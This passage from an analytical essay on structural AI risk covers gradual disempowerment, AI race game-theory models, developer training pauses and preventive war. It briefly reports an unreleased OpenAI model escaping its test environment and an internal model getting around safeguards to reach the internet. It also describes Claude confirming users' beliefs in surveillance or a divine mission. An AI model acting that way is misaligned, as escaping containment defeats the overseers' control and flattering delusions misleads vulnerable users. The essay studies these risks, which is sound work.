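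Christiano also asked why people who care only about power would pull ahead, when people who care about human flourishing can invest for growth too. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to invest in the ruthless businesses or copy them. He also thought such businesses would cooperate well with each other because they share simple aims. Christiano didn't see why they would, since a US manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would lose money and be outcompeted. Critch replied that companies would still make deals that benefited both sides, but he never gave the concrete example of cooperation between national industries that Christiano had asked for.

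In the same discussion, Critch put the chance of extinction this century through a race of this kind at 10% or more, and said the figure had fallen over the previous three years.

### How much of the story has happened

Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps. AI spreads while it is useful to people. Institutions then hand control to it because automation makes them faster and they prefer to deal with equally fast institutions. People fail to agree on when to slow down. Finally, the automated companies supply one another and have no commercial reason left to protect humans.

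AI is spreading because people find it useful, and some of the handover has begun. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, cites a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The chapter mentions biased algorithms in hiring and lending, so some firms were already letting software influence who gets a job or a loan. But a list of incidents doesn't show how many decisions firms delegate or how often managers overrule the software. By 2026 AI was also writing much of the code at leading AI companies, which is closer to the version of Critch's story that starts with engineering than to the one that starts with management. Human executives and boards still decide what those companies build and where the profits go.

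Evidence for the later steps is missing. Nobody knows whether automated companies would prefer to trade with each other, or whether companies that keep people in charge would lose enough business to disappear. Christiano and Critch disagree about the gap in growth rates, which nobody has measured and which would be hard to measure before fully automated companies exist. No group of companies mines, manufactures and trades without human workers, owners or customers, so there is no example of such a group using up what people need to live.

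Critch and Russell rely on analogies for these steps. Algal blooms live on sunlight and seawater and can poison swimmers as a side effect, so a system can harm people without needing them to sustain itself. Colonies have grown independent enough to revolt against the countries that founded them. Oil and tobacco companies have resisted regulation for decades, which is good evidence that a harmful industry can be hard to shut down. But those companies had millions of paying customers, and their owners and employees were human, so their history leaves open whether an industry could survive after it stopped serving anyone.

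## Losing influence over the economy, culture and the state

The Production Web ends with automated companies using up what humans need to live. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a less dramatic path, on which people lose control of their future even if no company behaves that ruthlessly. Davidson was answering this paper. Its six authors, who also include Krueger, presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

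The argument's premise is that institutions serve people largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers need readers. People influence these institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly by being necessary. For example, a government that wants to crush a protest needs police who will turn up and obey. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

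If AI systems do the work, people first lose the implicit influence that comes from being needed. Explicit influence may follow, since an institution that can manage without people has less reason to respect their votes or complaints. Institutions already reward some things people dislike, such as addictive products, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

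A commenter on Davidson's notes offered some support for the premise, writing that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and that they have needed those citizens' work. But the Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of Cambodia's population while depending on its labour, so being needed does not always protect people.

### Wages and ownership

Most people get their share of the economy's output mainly through their pay. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers could move to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do almost any task more cheaply than a person, including new ones. Pay would then shrink as a share of income, and people would matter less as customers, as in the Production Web.

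Davidson accepts that wages would disappear, but points out that humans would still own the companies. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, they are so easy to copy that competition among them should push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving nothing to save. If they somehow earned more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give it to people. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would favour AI systems that own property. A human owner can let an AI system invest for them with no supervision at all and still keep the proceeds. (This would avoid the delay that made Critch's boards cancel their meetings.)

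Davidson's argument protects only people who own something, which is why he worries about power concentration instead.

Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on dividends or benefits depend on the state more than workers do. Davidson didn't see why, since property already depends on the state completely. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf argued that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This seems right, so Davidson's objection holds only to the extent that the state is willing to protect owners it no longer needs.

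Kulveit also doubted that ordinary investors could keep up by buying a bit of everything, because it's hard to know what to buy while technology is transforming the economy. The person answering for him noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant responded that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as humans, so they would make well-connected humans richer, which is a different problem.

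Taxing AI may also be harder than Davidson first assumed. One critic pointed out that a machine has many ways to blur the line between consumption and investment. If an AI system's spending on itself counts as a business expense, it goes untaxed, and part of the economy then serves the AI system. Davidson noted that this could happen even if AI systems earned no wages. To make people less dependent on yearly handouts, he suggested that the state could give everyone a stake paid for by taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. This would still depend on the government leaving those accounts alone.

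American income statistics show part of what the paper predicts. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the country's total income from production, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Most of the decline in labour's share of income happened before modern AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, uses a different measure that covers businesses outside farming. On that measure, labour's share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, was between 54% and 57% for most of the years since 2010, and was 53.7% in early 2026. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers' share of America's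 income is at a record low*. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the recent productivity gains came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

A falling labour share of income suggests that companies depend less on workers, because they pay less for labour per dollar of output. But the share is a rough measure even of that dependence. It doesn't show how much output companies would lose if everyone stopped working, and a general strike would still shut down most of the economy.

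Labour's share of income is even weaker evidence about whether humans are losing control. The other half of the income consists of profits, interest and rent, which mostly reach human owners in the end, plus taxes on production and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Profit margins reached a record in the same quarter that labour's share was 52.8%, so the figures fit Davidson's prediction of rich human owners at least as well as they fit the disempowerment of everyone. Total pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If an economy doubles in size and the share falls from 60% to 50%, total pay rises by two thirds.

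Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's. That would help, but humans could still be directing AI that accounts for a large share. Better evidence of lost control would be, for example, owners trying and failing to change what their companies do.

### Who shapes what people want

Ideas and customs compete, just as companies do. A creed that told its followers to stop eating would die out with them, and a society whose customs left people too ill to work would lose out to its neighbours. Culture has therefore had to keep people alive and productive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit disappears once AI systems do the work and produce most of the stories, news and arguments, so a culture could harm people and still thrive. Davidson thinks this is one of the paper's best points.

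Davidson doubts that it would lead to disaster, though, as long as humans have most of the money. AI systems may produce the culture, but humans would choose what to consume, and they have strong instincts against dying. Some people would fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, as already happens on TikTok. But he argues that they would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy the people who were flourishing.

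Kulveit thought this relied too much on economics, which usually takes people's preferences as given. Culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. His example was right-wing American discussion on Twitter, where anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan have a good deal of influence. Kulveit thinks the people running these accounts affect what even Elon Musk believes, although he is more than ten million times richer than they are.

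Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. He also said that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence, which is how selection against bad ideas should work. The person answering for Kulveit wasn't reassured by human ownership, because the owners might be shareholders in a company that competes to make the most clickable content, and many people already produce clickbait for money.

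Another participant thought AI might make it easier to resist hostile ideas. The French court read Voltaire, who criticised the aristocracy, because few writers were as witty. An equally witty writer who flattered aristocrats might have won the court over, but there wasn't one. AI would make good writing cheap. Even if groups that favour humans paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing content, their output might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and readers could choose the version they liked. This answers the worry about being outspent, but not Kulveit's point that readers' tastes are shaped by what they have read.

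*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI affects people's beliefs and choices. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic and studied its chatbot, Claude. Their two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on the disempowerment paper.

The study concerns individuals rather than institutions. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into judging that wildlife matters less than they really believe, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone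 who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no less empowered.

Because chat transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a user handing moral decisions to the chatbot, whether or not harm followed. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

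| What the study counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% each |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, about society and culture, or about health and wellness | About 5% each |
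| The same, about software development | Under 1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which keeps the overall rates low. Even so, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. Other users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it.

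The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human rater's, but there are only four levels, so a human might call a "severe" case "moderate". The counts of actual harm probably miss many cases, since a user who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

Moderate and severe potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to give feedback on. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the type of user who gives feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more.

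In the study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This is its most relevant finding for the argument about culture, because it counts against the view that consumers' immediate preferences will protect them. Davidson can reply that he relies on a slower process, in which people see over several years who is doing well and copy them. The study can't test that, because it covers single conversations. But most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them, so the slower process would have to work mainly through other people noticing the damage.

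The study also doesn't show that AI is changing what institutions do. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it might do so through competition between people who use AI and people who don't, before AI systems replace people outright. If AI users win because they are faster, even though their work reflects their values less well, the economy and culture will gradually reflect people's values less. Nobody has measured whether this is happening.

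### Keeping the title and losing the power

Governments have had to bargain with the people they rule because they need taxes from workers, obedience from soldiers and police, and competent officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken each of these needs. A state could tax a few AI companies, automate its security forces, and use AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws. Politicians might formally make decisions while relying on AI for advice on what to decide and even what the law already says.

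States that live on oil money give some idea of the result. They need little tax from their citizens, and many give them little say. Norway, however, had strong institutions before it found oil, and it remained democratic afterward. The comparison therefore supports the weaker claim that rulers can more easily ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

Davidson doubts that the most powerful people would lose their influence along with ordinary citizens. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up powerless if their AI systems did what they wanted. They would have truthful advisers warning them of the danger, and they would be few enough to make a deal. They would also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate.

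Kulveit answered that formal power doesn't always remain real power. Britain still does many things in the name of the King, who decides almost none of them. Its tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that began collecting customs around the thirteenth century. Kings then had a lot of say over the duties and could use the money, but the monarch no longer controls the revenue.

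One critic objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament, and his opponents beheaded him. James II tried again and lost his throne to a king who accepted much tighter limits. Britain's American colonies rebelled over taxes, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. British monarchs peacefully gave up their remaining power only after these events. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems violently seizing some countries and the rest then surrendering, which is close to the usual story of AI takeover.

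A different participant thought kings had also lost power because they were no longer useful. Medieval lords needed someone to settle their disputes, and they could remove a king who became too unpopular. Once kings had enough power to rule without the lords, the lords had less reason to want a king. This account fits Kulveit's premise better than his own example does, because it makes the king's position depend on being needed.

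The example of kings shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it's a weaker guide to how a president would lose power. Kings lost power to other people who wanted it and organised to take it. If no AI system wants power, a president has no such rival, and the loss of power needs another explanation.

Kulveit thinks leaders can lose control of the state without anyone taking it from them. He thinks the person in charge of a large organisation is often more its servant than its master, and he expects institutions to use AI systems that are loyal to the institution. If the US government's AI systems serve the state in general, he argues, its leaders will gradually be reduced to approving decisions they didn't make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, and he expects both citizens and the state to resist that. Davidson asked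 why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals, and why an AI system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared aims, such as protecting its people.

Kulveit's two options also leave out how civil services already work. Officials take orders from a minister, within limits set by courts and legislatures. AI systems could in principle follow the same rules. But those rules work partly because human officials can refuse an illegal order, leak it or resign, and it isn't clear what would replace those checks.

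One of Kulveit's co-authors thought leaders might give up power knowingly. A leader could accept an arrangement that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI system do as it likes. Taking such a deal gives a leader a short-term advantage, which puts pressure on others to do the same. Leaders who want to cooperate may still fail, because there's no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Someone else pointed out that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers even now, so access to good advice doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Davidson replied that AI advisers seemed more likely to give enough warning of a future in which everybody died than of one that was much worse than it could have been.

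### How one loss leads to another

Each of these arguments relies on the others. Owners are safe as long as the state protects them, which it does as long as they have some influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect losses of influence in one area to spread to the others. Companies that depend less on people can use their money to lobby for weaker labour and consumer laws. Those laws then help them automate further, and a culture that admires automation makes both the weaker laws and the automation easier to accept.

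Davidson noticed that the links between the economy, culture and the state could also help people, who start out in control of all three and could use each to keep the other two. He had read the paper as saying that people would lose economic power first, and he thought that if they kept their wealth, they would probably keep control of culture and the state too. A co-author replied that the process could just as well begin with culture, if people came to believe it was good to hand as much power as possible to AI. Davidson accepted that ordinary economic competition could push culture in that direction.

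How far losses spread depends on how strongly the domains affect each other. Suppose, for illustration, that people lose 10 points of economic influence, and that each point lost in either the economy or politics causes a loss of half a point in the other. The first 10 points lead to a loss of 5 in politics, which leads to a loss of another 2.5 in the economy, and so on. The total economic loss is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5²), or about 13 points. If each point lost causes a loss of 0.9 points in the other domain, the total is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or about 53. If it causes a loss of one point or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. The same arithmetic applies to gains, so a strong connection also makes early success in protecting people's influence more valuable.

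Nobody has estimated these numbers for real institutions, and they could change as people react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. For a while, though, many of the people losing income would still have votes, and some would still have jobs the economy depended on. They could use either to slow the process if they recognised it in time and agreed on what to do.

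## Races between AI developers and between states

Gradual disempowerment could take decades, but competition might also cause a much quicker disaster if a developer releases a dangerous system because it fears a rival will release one first. Carlsmith argued that a cautious developer can fall behind in a race, which pushes the others to be less careful. States could face the same pressure.

### How much safety a team gives up

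*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

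In a model of an AI race, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners on safety. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

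If two completely hostile teams (e = 1) with μ = 1 know neither their own skill nor each other's, and both choose the same safety level s, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that then lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. At a safety level of 0.9 the gain is 0.009, so the team benefits from lowering its safety. This remains true until safety falls to 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with a 50% chance of disaster.

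Both teams are worse off in the equilibrium, where each has an expected value of 0.25. With complete safety, each would have an even chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of 0.5.

When nobody knows anyone's skill, the general formula is s = μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. Extra teams lower safety because each team becomes less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a win more dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases.

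| Teams | Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing teams' skills makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows no one's skill, including its own, has to plan for an average race. If all the teams' skills are public, the leader can take full precautions when it is far ahead, but it drops most of them when the runner-up is close. If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams take few precautions, and one of them wins whenever all the teams are weak. This produces an exception to the rule that more teams raise the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from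 3% to about 1%, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring lines of research where risk-taking gains little. Their model leaves out the risk that merging could concentrate power. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent such a concentration. A single merged project might be less prone to accidents but much more useful to a would-be dictator.

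Nobody knows the real values of e or μ, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI determines the entire outcome and that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to risk coming second.

### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that racers won't become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse if it would hit everyone equally. In the paper's model, two players, such as the United States and China, are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the investment cost and wins the whole prize if the system is safe, but both players suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

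Suppose the investment costs 10, the prize is worth 30, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. The first to deploy expects 24 from the prize, minus 20 for the catastrophe and 10 for the investment, for a total of −6. The other player gets no prize and faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it expects −20. Each would rather lose 6 than 20, so each tries to go first. If the catastrophe cost 1,000 instead, the first to deploy would expect −186 and the other −200. Going first would still be better by 14, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both players.

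In this example, going first beats going second whenever the prize exceeds 12.5 (10 ÷ 0.8), however bad the catastrophe. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 37.5 ((10 + 20) ÷ 0.8). Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 moves the upper end of the region to 262.5 and leaves the lower end at 12.5. A planner who counted both players' losses in the original example would wait until the prize reached 62.5.

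The result assumes, among other things, that somebody will deploy. In Tan's model, a player who holds back gets the follower's payoff of −20. If both could hold back, each would get 0, and with a prize of 30 neither would gain by deploying. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a research institute, in which players choose at the start whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan argues that the race has already begun, so each player should expect the other to speed up. Testing that claim would take evidence about governments and companies, which the model doesn't provide.

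The model also assumes that both players' systems are equally dangerous. Tan relaxes this assumption for players who think their own system is safer. A player who gives their own system an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's 60% expects a payoff of −40 from waiting, so they have an even stronger reason to go first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe speeds up the race.

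But the same formula can favor waiting. If the rival's system has a 95% chance of being safe, the expected loss is 5 from waiting and 6 from deploying, so it's better to let the rival go first. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000, each percentage point of difference in safety changes the expected loss by 100, more than three times the prize. The catastrophe therefore affects the decision unless the two systems have exactly the same chance of causing it, and the worse it is, the more the decision depends on which system each player thinks is safer.

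Tan also assumes that more safety research makes a system safer, but he compares the first and second player at the same moment, so holding back doesn't make anyone safer. If one player's holding back gave the other six more months of safety work, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the decision.

Finally, in the model, the winner takes the whole prize. Tan shows that sharing it can close the suicide region. In the example, giving the second player 40% raises the point at which going first is worthwhile from 12.5 to 62.5, which is where the planner would deploy. With equal shares, going first is never worthwhile. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system also works, because it doesn't cancel out. To match the planner's choice, it would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, and Tan accepts that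 no company or state could put up that much money in advance. A smaller penalty would still shrink the region.

Tan expects better monitoring to help while both players are far from AGI, since neither needs to hurry if it can see that the other isn't close. Near the end of the race, a player who sees the other about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system. Public knowledge is similarly dangerous in the older model when the race is close.

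### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Even a purely selfish state might do better not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and changes two of them. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| What the two states do | Payoffs that supporters assume | Payoffs after both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
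| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Critics of racing assign a lower payoff to the outcome in which both sides race because they think supporters of racing underestimate the danger. If AI progress runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one arrives. Tests for dangerous abilities are much less useful if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them. New laws and treaties also take time, however fast the technology moves.

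Racing alone is less worthwhile for a state because coming first might not let it dominate the others. Dominance could require a very large lead, which rivals can prevent by stealing the leader's model, copying it by training on its outputs, or sabotaging the data centre. The leader could also lose control of its own AI systems, and then no state would win.

After both changes, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But if the rival races, racing still gives 1 and holding back gives 0, so with these numbers racing is never the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that races persuades others that they must race too, while one that holds back can still use deterrence or offer an agreement. They also note that extinction might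 be much worse than losing to a rival. If so, holding back could be better even against a rival that races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument also makes it important not to see a race where there isn't one. In 2025, they thought the world was not yet in a race to AGI, because governments had invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public statements or known investments that it was racing to AGI. If American leaders believed China was racing and sped up their own development in response, they could start a race.

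Competition can also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he doesn't say which practices spread, so they might be ones that require little sacrifice. Amodei also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real", and that a company gains influence by leading but also speeds up the whole field.

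### What developers and governments have done

Some recent conduct by AI developers fits the models. In May 2024 OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, after both its leaders resigned. Tan treats the closure as a sign that developers trade safety for speed, and notes that researchers who left OpenAI complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention reports that OpenAI broke its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. But a company can close a team for many reasons, and commercial deadlines would exist even without a race to AGI.

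Governments and companies also cite rivals when arguing against rules. The US government's AI Action Plan from July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. OpenAI has argued that certain rules, including some on copyrighted material, would damage America's chances against China. This is weak evidence that rivalry erodes safeguards, because copyright rules don't prevent catastrophes, and a company that disliked them would have reason to mention China whether or not it felt threatened.

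Two leading developers slowed down in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI) pointed to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early signs that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an OpenAI training delay in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

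Tan expects that even a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race much unless it led to new liability rules or prize-sharing. OpenAI slowed down after a much smaller incident, but this is weak evidence against Tan's prediction. A developer whose model escapes can lose customers and trust while its rivals are unharmed, and in Tan's model, losses that fall only on whoever deploys do encourage caution. Developers might respond differently to a danger they all share.

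On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and other projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

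StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One reader in the discussion asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks refining them. Another thought that by faking a pause, the company would lose its credibility for very little gain.

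Even a real pause of this kind may not slow AI much. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimated the effect with its own model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of its length, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if it stayed in place while AI increasingly took over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

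Anthropic could still lose more in sales or reputation than two or three days of progress, and according to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But the announcement is only weak evidence against the race models. In the version where every team can see the others' progress, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by its hostility, so a developer near the front can be somewhat cautious. Six weeks is less than the few months that Amodei says typically separate American companies. It would be much harder to reconcile the models with a company knowingly giving up its lead for safety.

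Amodei rejects stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years and America's lead is far shorter than that. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Both men would therefore let a foreign rival limit how long they hold back, which is evidence of competitive pressure. Amodei also mentions some movement towards cooperation, with the White House taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

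One of StanislavKrym's readers defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with an argument very close to Tan's saviour premium. The reader argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has about an 80% chance of going well when you build it and only 60% when anyone else does. Tan thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified their companies' work this way. They can't all be right that their own company is the safest. But Amodei says the Race to the Top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

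### Whether such a disaster is structural

If a developer rushes out a misaligned system and it kills everyone, the disaster is structural only in the contributory sense, and it counts towards the attributable share of both the race and the misalignment. The race's share depends on how much careful developers could have reduced the risk. In the two-team example, they could have eliminated it, so ending the race would cut the risk from 50% to zero, and the race's share is 100%. If even the most careful developer faced a 20% chance of disaster, and racing raised it to 60%, the share would be (60 − 20) ÷ 60, or two thirds. If alignment were so hard that care made no difference, the share would be zero.

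Racing can also raise risks that don't require misalignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophes that a race would make more likely, and only takeover by misaligned AI depends on systems having the wrong goals. The other four are misuse of aligned AI, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, gradual disempowerment, and preventive war. Preventive war is the most directly linked to the race, since a state might attack a rival to stop it from building AGI first.

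## War between great powers

Preventive war is only one way AI could help start a war between great powers. AI might also make a state doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, leave too little time in a crisis to check a false alarm, or reduce the expected losses from fighting enough to make war seem worthwhile. None of these dangers requires a misaligned system, so war is a serious candidate for a catastrophe caused by structural risk rather than misalignment.

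### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that no other state could resist the leader, even with nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain such an advantage. They think a government might take the same risk if it saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. An AI race would also add to existing tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

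The same paper gives reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to fight over it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state for doing something that looks harmless.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that the chance of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what it would lose and may have the weapons to win, while a state without it would risk nuclear retaliation based on a prediction of what AGI would be worth.

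The leading state could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might be able to keep its adversaries from going to war by making them somewhat more confident that it wouldn't dominate them, even if they weren't completely convinced.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the threat of attack to create stability. They call their proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and with missile strikes on data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects this, none tries to build superintelligence alone, and the race slows down.

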